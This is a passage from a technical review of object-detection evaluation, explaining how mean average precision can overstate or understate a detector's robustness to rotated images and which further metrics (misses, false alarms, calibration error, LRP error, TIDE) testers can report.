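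In one of their examples, a detector makes four detections for four objects, and only the last is wrong, so its AP is 0.75. It then adds eight lower-confidence, slightly shifted copies of its detections, and the fourth copy happens to fit the missed object. That copy is at rank 8, where precision is 4/8, so it adds 0.5/4 = 0.125 and raises AP to 0.875. The detector now has four correct detections instead of three, but eight errors instead of one.

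The effect is large in real networks. Jena and colleagues compared ordinary non-maximum suppression with a softer variant by Bodla and colleagues, which lowers the scores of overlapping detections instead of deleting them. The softer rule added 5 correct detections and 286 false ones, and AP didn't penalize the false ones. They also cite an experiment from the DETR paper in which relabelling every "background" answer with its second-choice class raised mAP by 2 points but made the detector report 100 objects in every image.

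They then compared networks that outline objects, all with the same ResNet-50 backbone, on COCO's validation images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so large numbers of false alarms lower it:

| Network | AP | F1 | Detections with the wrong class, per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 37.2 | 38.4 | 0.63 |
| CondInst | 37.4 | 30.7 | 1.35 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 37.4 | 23.3 | 2.19 |
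| QueryInst | 37.5 | 17.1 | 2.78 |
| SOLOv2 | 37.6 | 20.8 | 1.13 |
| SOLOv2 with hedged detections removed | 34.7 | 43.3 | 0.94 |

The first five networks are within 0.4 points of each other in AP, but their F1 scores range from 17 to 38. Removing the hedged detections from SOLOv2 doubled its F1 but lowered its AP by 2.9 points, to the lowest in the table.

Jena and colleagues didn't measure the effect of rotation, and they scored outlines, not boxes, so how much hedging rotation causes is an open question. A detector might hedge on an upside-down sheep by returning the same box three times, as a sheep at 0.30, a dog at 0.25 and a cow at 0.20. Non-maximum suppression works within each class, so it keeps all three. The sheep counts as found, and the other two are false alarms that rank below most real dogs and cows, so they lower mean average precision only slightly. But an operator who lowered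 the threshold to 0.2 to catch tilted animals would get three detections for one animal.

### Averages over objects, classes and angles

If a test rotates a share s of the objects and the detector keeps a fraction r of its score on those, its retention over all objects is roughly

$$R\approx 1-s(1-r)$$

Zlotnikov and colleagues measured such a small loss over whole photographs because only about one object in seven was rotated. Averaging also shrinks the differences between detectors. The gap in retention between the best and worst of the five fell from about 12 points on the rotated objects alone to 2 points over all objects, and Faster R-CNN moved ahead of Deformable DETR. Calculating r from R doesn't recover the lost detail, because a one-point error in R becomes a seven-point error in r.

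This kind of dilution doesn't arise when the camera rolls, because every object in the picture is then tilted.

Mean average precision (mAP) averages over classes by definition, which can hide a large loss on a common class. Suppose each of COCO's 80 classes has an AP of 50, and rotation halves the AP for "person" only. The mAP falls from 50 to 49.7, keeping 99.4% of its value, although the detector has lost half its score on the class that contains 30% of the labelled objects. Oranges, frisbees and sports balls look much the same at any angle, and each of these classes counts as much in mAP as "person" does.

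Including mild angles in an average can also overstate robustness. Kalra and colleagues' upright-trained RetinaNet kept 74% of its unrotated mAP at 30°, but 89% when averaged over 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°. Either figure could be reported as robustness to "rotations up to 30°", though the average includes unrotated images. The average is reasonable if the camera spends equal time at each angle. But a vehicle that rolls to 30° only in an emergency needs the detector most at that angle, which would count least in an average weighted by time.

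The average can also hide differences by object size. Across Zlotnikov and colleagues' five detectors, rotation reduced the share of objects with any usable box by 1.6% overall and by 3.7% for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Both drops are modest, but small objects are often the distant ones that a driver would most like to know about early.

### Looser boxes behind AP50

AP50 counts a box that barely reaches an IoU of 0.50 the same as a perfect one, so it can hide boxes that become looser. Suppose a detector draws perfect boxes on upright photographs but makes every box a third too wide and a third too tall on rotated ones. The IoU falls from 1 to 9/16, or 0.56. AP50 is still perfect, but the full COCO score drops from 1.0 to 0.2 because the boxes pass only two of its ten thresholds, 0.50 and 0.55.

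Judged by AP50 alone, Kalra and colleagues' RetinaNet trained on loose boxes looked slightly more robust than the upright-trained version. That conclusion might be fair for counting sheep in an image, but a robot that has to grasp an object, or a landing aid that computes its position from a runway's corners, needs the tighter boxes.

Tilting an object also makes overlap with its box a weaker guide to overlap with the object itself. Hall and colleagues show a detection of an aeroplane that passes the 0.5 limit while covering 16% of the aeroplane's pixels. A thin upright pole fills its box, so any box that passes at 0.5 covers at least half of the pole. Turned by 45°, the pole runs along the diagonal of a square that is otherwise empty. A box 0.71 times the square's width and height, pushed into one of the corners the pole doesn't touch, has an IoU of 0.5 but covers only 41% of the pole. Reinke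 and colleagues draw cases with a looser limit of 0.3 in which a box counted as correct misses a diagonal structure altogether. They recommend caution with box overlap for long, slanted objects, and rotation slants many long objects that were upright.

### Equal losses on COCO-O and unequal misses

Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that mAP hides differences in robustness. They scored their five detectors on COCO-O, a collection of sketches, cartoons and bad-weather photographs, and every one lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of its mAP. But when the researchers applied their own manipulations, the same detectors' missed objects increased by 23.5% to 71.8%.

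The two halves of the comparison come from different images, however. The figures for misses belong to a test in which Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the background behind one object in each photograph, with 30 new scenes per photograph, and no object was rotated. A detector can respond to cartoons and to strange backgrounds in unrelated ways. The comparison therefore shows that losing the same mAP on one test doesn't imply the same rise in misses on another. Showing that mAP conceals the misses would take both measurements on the same images, which their paper also contains:

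| Detector | Share of clean AP50 kept, new backgrounds | Rise in missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| D-FINE | 0.79 | 57.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.78 | 71.8% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.75 | 27.1% |
| RF-DETR | 0.75 | 51.4% |

On the same images, AP50 separates YOLO26 from the rest but not Deformable DETR from RF-DETR, whose misses rose almost twice as fast. That gap is better evidence for the argument than the COCO-O comparison, though it comes from only one pair of detectors.

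As with the rotated objects, the percentages may exaggerate the differences. If one detector initially missed 40 objects in 100 and another missed 15, rises of 27% and 72% would each add about 11 misses.

Zlotnikov and colleagues compute AP50 with a confidence cut-off of 0.25, which excludes the very weak boxes that raise an ordinary AP. Their AP50 should therefore track missed objects more closely than usual. The mAP that most papers report, with no cut-off, could hide more missed objects than Zlotnikov and colleagues' table suggests.

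### Recalibration as a reply

Defenders of AP can answer much of this. AP deliberately covers all thresholds because a benchmark has to serve applications that need different ones. Reinke and colleagues describe it as a ranking metric that was never designed to measure calibration, for example whether boxes with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If rotation halves every score, the operator can halve the threshold. On this view, AP should not fall, because the detector can still tell objects from background and only the scale of its scores has changed.

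Recalibration can recover detections lost to low confidence if the detector still draws the correct boxes and ranks them above false alarms. Consider two detectors that each find all ten upright objects without false alarms. On rotated images, the first finds all ten at half the confidence, while the second finds five at full confidence and draws no box for the others. Their APs on the rotated images are 1.0 and 0.5. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the first detector reports nothing, so AP badly overstates how it would perform as installed. After recalibration, it reports all ten objects. The second reports five both before and after, because recalibration can't add the missing boxes.

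Recalibration usually passes the scores through a fixed increasing function, such as temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant. Such a function keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change AP or repair a ranking in which tilted objects fall below false alarms. A correction that depends on the angle can change the order. In the pooled example, doubling the scores from the rotated photographs restores the AP from about 0.61 to 0.683. An aircraft or a drone measures its own roll and could apply such a correction. A phone app that receives a stored photograph often couldn't, and a camera's roll sensor can't detect that a single object is lying on its side in an upright room.

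If the angle is unknown, the operator has to lower the threshold for every photograph, which can add many false alarms. In Hall and colleagues' tests, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 gained Faster R-CNN about 5,400 objects and 110,000 false alarms, or 20 false alarms for each extra object. The ratio was 25 for SSD-300 and 7 for YOLOv3. Those tests used upright photographs and a large change of threshold, so a smaller adjustment for tilt should add fewer false alarms per extra object. Still, if a detector keeps its mAP under rotation because of boxes scored at 0.1, a new threshold won't easily make it usable.

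Oksuz and colleagues found on COCO that the best threshold also differs between classes. A simple video detector performed better with a separate threshold for each class than with one for all classes. Setting thresholds for each class on tilted images requires labelled tilted examples of every class.

Zlotnikov and colleagues' test of lowering the threshold step by step can also show in advance whether recalibration is worth trying. No practical threshold can close whatever gap in recall remains at 0.01. If the gap mostly closes and the surviving boxes have much lower scores than before, recalibration is the natural remedy. Zlotnikov and colleagues also plot the highest score that any well-placed box gives each object. A fall in confidence would move objects from high scores to middling ones. In their plots, most of the affected objects moved to zero, meaning they had no well-placed box,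 and the rest kept nearly the same high scores.

That pattern describes the manipulations as a whole, and the evidence that missing boxes are the larger problem is weaker for rotation alone. But confidence also fell only slightly under rotation. Even if unrotated objects diluted the fall, confidence on the rotated ones would have dropped by only about 10%, for example from 0.90 to 0.81. A drop that small would push few confident boxes below a threshold of 0.25, so recalibration alone seems unlikely to recover most of the 43% of AP50 that the detectors lost on rotated objects.

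## When mean average precision understates robustness

Mean average precision (mAP) can also fall sharply on tilted photographs when the detector still finds nearly everything. Slightly looser predicted boxes, merging several angles into one test, or scoring against incomplete labels can each cause this. These effects occur even when the tester has drawn tight boxes around the transformed objects, so they add to any drop that loose labels cause.

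### Every object found, almost half the score lost

Suppose a detector finds every object and raises no false alarms on both upright and tilted photographs. On the upright photographs, its boxes have an IoU of 0.92 with the labels, which passes nine of COCO's ten thresholds, so mAP is 0.9. On the tilted photographs, the IoU is 0.72, which passes only the five thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70, so mAP is 0.5. The detector retains 56% of its mAP, even though its AP50 is 1.0 on both sets.

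Box shifts that look small can lower mAP considerably. For an object 100 pixels square, a box of the right size has an IoU of 0.92 if it sits 4 pixels too far to one side and 0.72 if it sits 16 pixels too far. Between 0.50 and 0.95, each 0.05 drop in IoU lowers mAP by a tenth of the full score, so mAP falls about twice as fast as the overlap. The effect is largest for small objects, because the IoU of a box around a 20-pixel object drops to 0.72 after a shift of just over 3 pixels.

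COCO's scoring program prints AP50 and AP75 beside mAP, and comparing them is enough to spot the problem. In the example, AP75 falls from 1.0 to 0 while AP50 stays the same. Kalra and colleagues' RetinaNet showed this pattern after training on loose boxes, but hardly at all after training on upright photographs. This is only one detector, but it suggests checking the training boxes before attributing a drop in mAP to the metric.

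### Which uses need a tight box

A search team needs to know only roughly where a missing person is, so a box that is 16 pixels off will do. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on drone photographs of people with added smoke, rain, darkness and other disaster effects. It counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. It also measured how far the box moved when a detector found the same person in both the clean and the altered photograph. The boxes mostly stayed on the person. The main failure was a missing box, which leaves the operator with a frame that looks the same as a correctly searched empty one. The study didn't rotate the photographs, but for finding missing people, AP50 and the number of people missed matter much more than mAP.

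Measuring an object requires a much better-fitting box than detecting it does. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) estimates the size of litter in rivers from upright boxes. If a bottle 100 pixels long and 30 wide floats at 45°, its tightest upright box is about 92 pixels square, so the estimated length is 8% too small and the estimated width is about three times the true width. The paper avoids this bias by evaluating only objects that lie horizontally or vertically. A detector could have a perfect mAP on upright boxes and still give the wrong size for tilted objects.

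Oriented boxes would solve the bottle problem, but a small angle error lowers IoU more for long objects. If a square box is off by 10°, its IoU with the correct box is 0.86. For a ship five times as long as it is wide, the same error gives 0.65, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark of drone photographs, reports AP75 beside AP50 for this reason. In *ARS-DETR* (2023), the detector Rotated FCOS scores 72.5 at AP50 and 39.8 at AP75 on the aerial photographs of DOTA. AP50 is enough for counting ships, but estimating their headings requires AP75.

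### Merging angles into one ranking

Suppose a test set contains five upright and five rotated objects of one class. On the upright photographs, the detector makes five correct detections at a confidence of 0.9 and five false ones at 0.5. On the rotated photographs, it makes five correct detections at 0.4 and five false ones at 0.2. Each half, scored separately, has an average precision (AP) of 1.0 because every correct detection ranks above every false one.

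In the merged ranking, the five false alarms at 0.5 come before the five correct detections at 0.4. Precision is 1 for the first five objects. For the other five, smoothing raises precision to 10/15, its value at the last correct detection, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.83. The merged AP is below 1 even though the detector separates objects from background perfectly at each angle.

The merged score is still right about something, as the possible operating thresholds show:

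| Operating threshold | Objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all photographs | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 for all photographs | 10 | 5 |
| 0.6 for upright, 0.3 for rotated | 10 | 0 |

No single threshold finds all ten objects without false alarms. Which AP is fairer depends on whether the system can change its threshold with the angle.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani argue for a fixed threshold. They chose each detector's threshold on clean images and used it throughout, because a team commits to a threshold before a mission. Tuning it for each condition, they reason, would measure a best case that nobody gets in the field. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a threshold tuned on ordinary data does not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change. On this view, 0.83 is the better figure.

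Other researchers treat the threshold as adjustable. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering it for low-quality images, so that a car is less likely to miss a pedestrian. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a small network to choose the threshold from a single unlabelled image, using the detector's internal features. They tested it on a YOLOv10 person detector with COCO photographs degraded in 17 ways. The best threshold moved from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on pixelated ones.

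Adjusting the threshold helped less than that shift suggests. Averaged over clean images and the 17 kinds of damage, F1 was 0.641 with the threshold from clean images, 0.660 with the network's choices and 0.662 with the best fixed threshold for each condition. Using the clean-image threshold, which was wrong by a factor of five on the worst images, lowered average F1 by only about 0.02. Rotation wasn't one of the 17, so the loss there could be larger or smaller, but the ten-object example probably exaggerates the harm of using one threshold.

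Correcting confidences separately for each angle also requires enough examples of each angle. Dave and colleagues had the same problem when they rescaled confidences separately for each class. Fitting the rescaling on training images raised the overall merged score but lowered the score for rare classes from 16.1 to about 13. Fitting it on the test images, which a real user can't do, raised the rare-class score to between 22 and 25. Correction could likewise lower the score for an angle with only a few labelled photographs.

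To detect the effect, a tester can compute AP on the same saved detections once per angle and once with all angles merged, giving each rotated copy its own image number. If the merged AP is well below the average of the separate ones, the tester can then multiply the confidences at each angle by a constant that makes the median confidence of the correct detections match the upright median. In the ten-object example, this rescaling restores the merged AP to 1.0. If the gap remains, it has another cause, such as many confident false alarms at one angle.

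### Unlabelled objects and disputed edges

COCO's labels omit many objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators search all 5,000 validation photographs again, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Most of the added objects are small, partly hidden or tightly packed. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% agreement on the class, missing objects amounted to 7.3% of the original total and badly placed boxes to 9.5%.

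They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels:

| Detector | mAP, original labels | mAP, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| YOLOv8-World | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 |

The order is largely stable, but two neighbouring pairs swap places: RT-DETR-L with YOLOv8-L, and Faster R-CNN with YOLOv8-World. The scores fell because the detectors missed many of the added objects, so the old labels had inflated them. On Cityscapes street scenes, all six scores rose. Missing labels can raise or lower a score, because an unlabelled object counts as a false alarm if the detector finds it but carries no penalty if the detector misses it.

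Sharper outlines have a more consistent effect. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, refined COCO's masks with a segmentation model and checked the validation set by hand. All 50 detectors they tested scored higher on the new masks, by up to 7.7 points, and several pairs swapped places in the ranking. For four strong detectors, cleaner outlines alone raised the average score from 49.6 to 57.3, and adding missing objects then lowered it to 55.6. The gain came at IoU thresholds of 0.75 and above, while AP50 hardly changed. These are mask scores, and the effect on box scores should be smaller because a box depends only on an outline's outermost points.

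Neither group rotated the photographs. Label errors cancel out in retention if they lower the upright and rotated scores by the same share, but there are at least two ways they might not.

Mean average precision can understate robustness when rotation changes the ranking of correct detections that have no labels, because these count as false positives. Suppose a detector finds ten labelled objects and two unlabelled ones. On the upright photographs, the unlabelled ones rank last and average precision (AP) is 1.0. On the rotated photographs, the detector still finds all twelve, but the unlabelled ones rank fifth and sixth, so AP falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10/12 = 0.9. With complete labels, AP would be 1.0 both times.

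Mean average precision can also understate robustness when the tester changes how the boxes are made. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues scored two detectors on upright PASCAL VOC photographs, first against hand-drawn boxes and then against boxes fitted to the masks. EfficientDet-D0's mean average precision fell from 43.8 to 36.2 and SSD300's from 41.8 to 32.5, though neither lost more than 2 points of AP50. A tester who used hand-drawn boxes for the clean score and mask boxes for the rotated one would report retention of 83% and 78% even if rotation had no effect on the detectors.

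Two boxes of the same kind drawn around the same object can differ by a pixel, which matters for tiny objects. For an object 10 pixels square, Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues' formulas give an average IoU of 0.83 when an annotator rounds each edge outward to a whole pixel, and 0.69 in the worst case. Annotators can disagree even more about oriented boxes, because a round object such as a storage tank has no natural angle. On DOTA, a detector that perfectly reproduced the hand-drawn oriented boxes would score 89.3 at AP50 but only 51.6 in mAP against boxes fitted to masks.

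Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, estimated how far people agree by scoring two annotators of the same LVIS photographs against each other. Agreement was between 62.6 and 67.5 mAP, and the best detector they tested reached 66.8. They treat this range as an upper limit for detectors, but a detector could exceed it. Every human box had the same confidence, so disagreements were spread through the whole ranking, whereas a detector can give doubtful objects low confidence. A detector can also learn the habits of whichever annotators labelled most of the data.

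Rotating an image can cut objects off at the edge of the frame, and people disagree about whether the labels for those objects should still count. Scoring the same detections twice, once with the cut-off objects kept and once with them ignored, shows how much of the drop in mean average precision comes from objects being cut off.

A tester can find unlabelled objects by checking the detector's most confident false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues ranked Grounding DINO's false alarms on COCO by confidence and compared them with the label errors they had found. At the best cut-off, 38% of the flagged boxes were real label errors, and the list contained 51% of all such errors. This simple method beat three purpose-built ones on all four datasets. A tester can check the top hundred or so false alarms on the rotated photographs for unlabelled objects. If there are many, marking those regions as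 ignored in both the upright and the rotated set corrects for them.

### A few rare classes behind the drop

COCO's 80 classes count equally toward mAP, so a few classes with unstable scores can lower it even when most objects are detected as well as before. Suppose that four classes with ten objects each lose 40 points of AP when the photographs are tilted, and the other 76 classes lose nothing. The mAP falls by 2 points, although the four classes contain about 0.1% of COCO's labelled validation objects. Kalra and colleagues' upright-trained RetinaNet lost only 1.7 points at 10°, so a 2-point drop like this could be mistaken for a real sensitivity to small tilts.

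Most scoring tools can print AP for each class. If the median loss across classes is near zero but the mean loss is 2 points, a few classes account for most of the drop. Recomputing both the clean and the rotated mAP without rare classes, such as those with fewer than 50 objects, shows how much those classes contributed. Testing several angles helps to separate noise from a real effect, since a class that depends on being upright should get steadily worse from 10° to 20° to 30°, while scores that change because of noise will go up and down. Some rare classes may really be that sensitive, so the tester should report them separately rather than drop them.

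Dave and colleagues propose ranking the detections of all classes together, which gives a steadier AP because each object has equal weight. On LVIS, raising the limit on detections per image increased the ordinary AP by 3.5 points but the merged AP by only 0.8. However, the merged AP can also fall because confidences shift differently in different classes, so a fall needs the same check as a fall after merging angles.

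### Keeping 80% of accuracy and 80% of mAP

The share of accuracy that a classifier keeps and the share of mAP that a detector keeps don't measure the same loss, though people often compare them. Suppose a classifier and a detector are both perfect on upright images, with classes of equal size. Rotation makes both mislabel 20% of objects. It also makes the detector draw 10% of its boxes too loosely to pass the overlap threshold, independently of the labeling errors.

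The classifier keeps 80% of its accuracy. If the detector also gets the class right for 80% of objects, and 90% of those have a good enough box, it correctly detects 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the objects. The other 28% of its detections are false alarms. If the false alarms all rank last, AP is 0.72. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, precision is about 0.72 throughout and AP is about 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52. The detector recognizes tilted objects exactly as well as the classifier, yet it keeps between 52% and 72% of its score.

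Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, measured part of this gap by giving a classifier the correct boxes and scoring its labels as detections. That removes every error of place and leaves only class and rank:

| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | AP with perfect boxes |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| COCO | 86.7 | 78.2 |
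| OpenImages | 69.0 | 58.9 |

AP is lower than accuracy in every case, and the gap widens as accuracy falls. Accuracy on OpenImages is 73% of its value on VOC, while AP is 64% of its value on VOC. The datasets have different classes, so this only roughly indicates how the two metrics would fall on a single dataset.

A classifier's lucky guesses also distort the comparison, but only when there are few classes. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so it hardly affects a comparison with ImageNet accuracy, and the compounding of errors matters much more.

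This arithmetic may explain part of the gap between the classifiers and detectors measured earlier. At 25°, ResNet-152 lost about 6.5% of its accuracy. Squaring the share it kept, as in the evenly spread case, gives a loss of about 13%. The upright-trained RetinaNet lost roughly 20% of its mAP at that angle, judging by its scores at 20° and 30°. On these rough numbers, somewhat under half of the detector's extra loss could come from how AP combines errors. The rest would come from boxes that no longer fit, objects it no longer finds, and the smaller, more crowded objects in COCO.

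To compare a detector with a classifier more fairly, a tester can take all the detector's boxes that overlap an object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and calculate the share with the right label. The change in this accuracy under rotation can be compared with the change in a classifier's accuracy. Objects without such a box are left out, so the tester has to count them separately. COCO's evaluation program can also ignore class labels when it matches boxes. If AP50 falls much less under rotation when classes are ignored, the detector is still finding the rotated objects, and most of the drop comes from wrong labels.

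## What to measure and report beside mean average precision

A fall in mean average precision (mAP) on tilted photographs can come from looser boxes, missing boxes, wrong labels or lower confidence, and each needs a different fix. Telling them apart requires other metrics, but these take little extra computing. A tester can save every detection with a confidence of at least 0.01, for the clean photographs and for each angle and shear factor, and compute the metrics from the saved files.

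### Scores at each angle, with intervals

The main part of a results table is one row per angle or shear factor, with the clean mAP, the modified mAP, the difference in points and the retention. Two detectors can rank in opposite orders by point difference and by retention, so a reader needs both. AP50 and AP75 need separate columns because a much larger fall in AP75 than in AP50 suggests looser boxes. When two detectors have different clean scores, a column for effective robustness helps, provided the tester has scored enough other detectors to fit a trend.

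Each figure also needs a confidence interval. To get one for retention on 5,000 photographs, the tester draws 5,000 of them at random with replacement, scores the clean and rotated versions, and divides the rotated mAP by the clean mAP. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each copy of a repeated photograph needs its own image number, or the scoring program will treat the extra detections as duplicates. To compare two detectors, the tester uses the same draws for both and records the difference between their retentions in each round.

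Zlotnikov and colleagues estimate the 95% margin of error as 1.96 times the average effect divided by the square root of the number of images, which assumes that the standard deviation equals the average. For the 93.5% rise in misses on 1,582 rotated objects, this gives ±4.6 points. That is probably too narrow, although they call it conservative. For a detector that misses 15% of the objects when upright and 29% at one rotated angle, the usual formula for a ratio of two proportions gives about ±17 points if every object missed upright is also missed when rotated, and ±27 if the two sets of misses are unrelated. The rise is still far from zero, but gaps of 20 points between detectors could be noise.

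### Misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold

The next two columns are the share of objects missed and the number of false alarms per image, at an operating threshold that the tester chose on clean photographs and then left alone. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* shows one way to choose it, called conformal risk control. The user sets a budget α for the average share of objects missed per image. With n labelled images and an average missed share R(τ) at threshold τ, the rule takes the highest threshold that satisfies

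$$\frac{n}{n+1}R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added terms are a safety margin for small samples. With a budget of 20% and 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% on those images. The rule keeps the expected share of misses on new images within the budget, as long as those images come from the same source as the first 100.

A detector's confidence threshold can be set on upright photographs to keep the share of missed objects within a budget. If the same threshold misses more than the budget allows on rotated photographs, the excess is a direct measure of harm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that, with a 20% budget, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. New thresholds for the night images restored the budget, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A rotation test can report, at each angle, the share of objects missed with the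 original threshold and the false alarms per image with a new one. Sometimes no threshold meets the budget, because the detector never draws a box for enough of the objects.

Often one detector has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms. The paper has the user choose a number λ, the false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and prefers the detector with the lower λ × misses + false alarms. The same total gives a rule for single boxes. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it adds 1 − p to the total on average and dropping it adds λp, so the system should keep it when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, the system should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real.

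Recall at a fixed threshold says nothing about other thresholds, and with the usual IoU limit of 0.5 it ignores loose boxes.

### Calibration error

The rule for single boxes works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning its confidence scores are true probabilities. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors tested on unfamiliar kinds of images, scores can become too high or too low when conditions change, and the error can differ by class and object size.

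The usual measure is detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The tester sorts the detections into bins by confidence and compares the share that is correct in each bin with the bin's average confidence:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{precision}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and N is the total. Average precision (AP) doesn't measure calibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023) gives an example in which the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS have the same AP on medium-sized objects, but FCOS is better calibrated.

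*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) bins detections by the position, width and height of the box as well as by confidence, which could reveal that a detector becomes overconfident about tall boxes when people lie on their sides. But five bins for each of the five quantities make 3,125 cells, many of which will hold few detections or none. For a rotation test, computing D-ECE separately at each angle is simpler.

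The worst flaw of detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) for this purpose is that it ignores missed objects. A detector that finds only half of the tilted objects still has a D-ECE of zero if the confidence of its boxes matches their precision. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) similarly argues that counting only true and false positives leaves out everything the network classed as background. D-ECE also depends on the confidence cut-off below which the tester discards boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D detectors, deals with this by averaging the error over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60.

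Poor calibration is often easy to repair. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the scores after training, beat a detector trained for calibration by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO. A tester who finds a large calibration error on rotated photographs should recalibrate the scores on a separate set of rotated photographs and measure again before calling the error a serious fault.

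### Localization recall precision error

Oksuz and colleagues designed localization recall precision (LRP) error to count misses, false alarms and loose boxes together at one operating threshold. With TP correct detections, FP false alarms and FN missed objects, it is

$$\text{LRP}=\frac{1}{TP+FP+FN}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{TP}\frac{1-\text{IoU}_i}{1-\tau}+FP+FN\right)$$

where τ is the IoU limit for a correct box, normally 0.5. A perfect box adds 0 to the sum, a box that barely passes adds 1, and each false alarm or miss adds 1. The result runs from 0, when the detector finds every object with a perfect box and no false alarms, to 1, when no detection matches any object.

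LRP error splits into three parts: the average of 1 − IoU over the correct boxes, the share of detections that are false alarms, and the share of objects missed. For the worked example with five objects and seven detections, in which one correct box has an IoU of 0.72 and the others are nearly perfect, the error changes with the threshold as follows:

| Operating threshold | Correct | False alarms | Misses | LRP error |
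|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |

The lowest value, 0.51, is the optimal LRP error (oLRP), and the threshold that produces it is a natural choice for deployment. The three parts of oLRP are 0.07 for box fit, 0.33 for false alarms and 0.20 for misses. Plotting the error against the threshold shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In Oksuz and colleagues' plots, the curve is nearly flat for the detector Cascade R-CNN but bends sharply for ATSS.

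The three parts of the LRP error can distinguish detectors that have the same AP. Two of the hypothetical detectors with an AP of 0.5 also have the same LRP error, 0.50, and the same F1 score, 0.67. One finds half of the objects, and the other adds a near-duplicate to every box. The first has a miss part of 0.50 and no false alarms, while the second has a false-alarm part of 0.50 and no misses. A tester should therefore always report the parts along with the total.

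Like AP, oLRP doesn't change when rotation lowers the confidences but keeps their order. If rotation halves all seven confidences, the best threshold moves from 0.20 to 0.10 and oLRP stays at 0.51. A system that keeps its threshold of 0.20 loses the correct detection that now scores 0.10, and its LRP error rises to 0.65. An evaluation of a deployed system should therefore report the LRP error at the clean threshold, along with oLRP to show how much a new threshold could recover.

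The metric from Oksuz and colleagues has two other weaknesses that matter under rotation. If the detector returns nothing for a class, the box-fit and false-alarm parts are undefined, and Oksuz and colleagues leave that class out of those averages. A detector that stops reporting its worst classes at 90° can then seem to draw better boxes. The metric also weights misses and false alarms equally by default, which suits few safety systems, although Oksuz and colleagues allow other weights.

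### Attributing lost AP with TIDE

LRP error counts a sheep labelled "dog" as a miss for sheep and a false alarm for dogs, without connecting the two. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, describe a toolbox that does connect them. It sorts every error into one of six types, using IoU limits of 0.5 and 0.1, and works from the saved detections:

| Error type | What the detector did | How TIDE repairs it |
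|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Corrects the class |
| Localization | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Replaces the box with the labelled one |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Deletes the detection |
| Duplicate | Right class and place, but a higher-scoring box already matched the object | Deletes the detection |
| Background | IoU of 0.1 or less with every object | Deletes the detection |
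| Missed object | No box, and no error above accounts for the object | Removes the object from the count |

TIDE repairs all errors of one type, recomputes AP, reports the gain, and undoes the repair before moving to the next type. COCO's own analysis program leaves earlier repairs in place, so the order affects the results. Removing a false positive raises precision more when few others remain, which makes error types repaired later look more important. When Bolya and colleagues moved background errors earlier in COCO's sequence, those errors looked much less important.

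The TIDE toolbox can reveal changes in error types that AP hides. When Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, rescored its outlines by how well they were expected to fit, AP50 rose by only 0.2 points, but localization errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points and background errors rose from 4.5 to 5.1. For rotation, the tester runs TIDE on the clean and rotated detections and compares the errors of each type.

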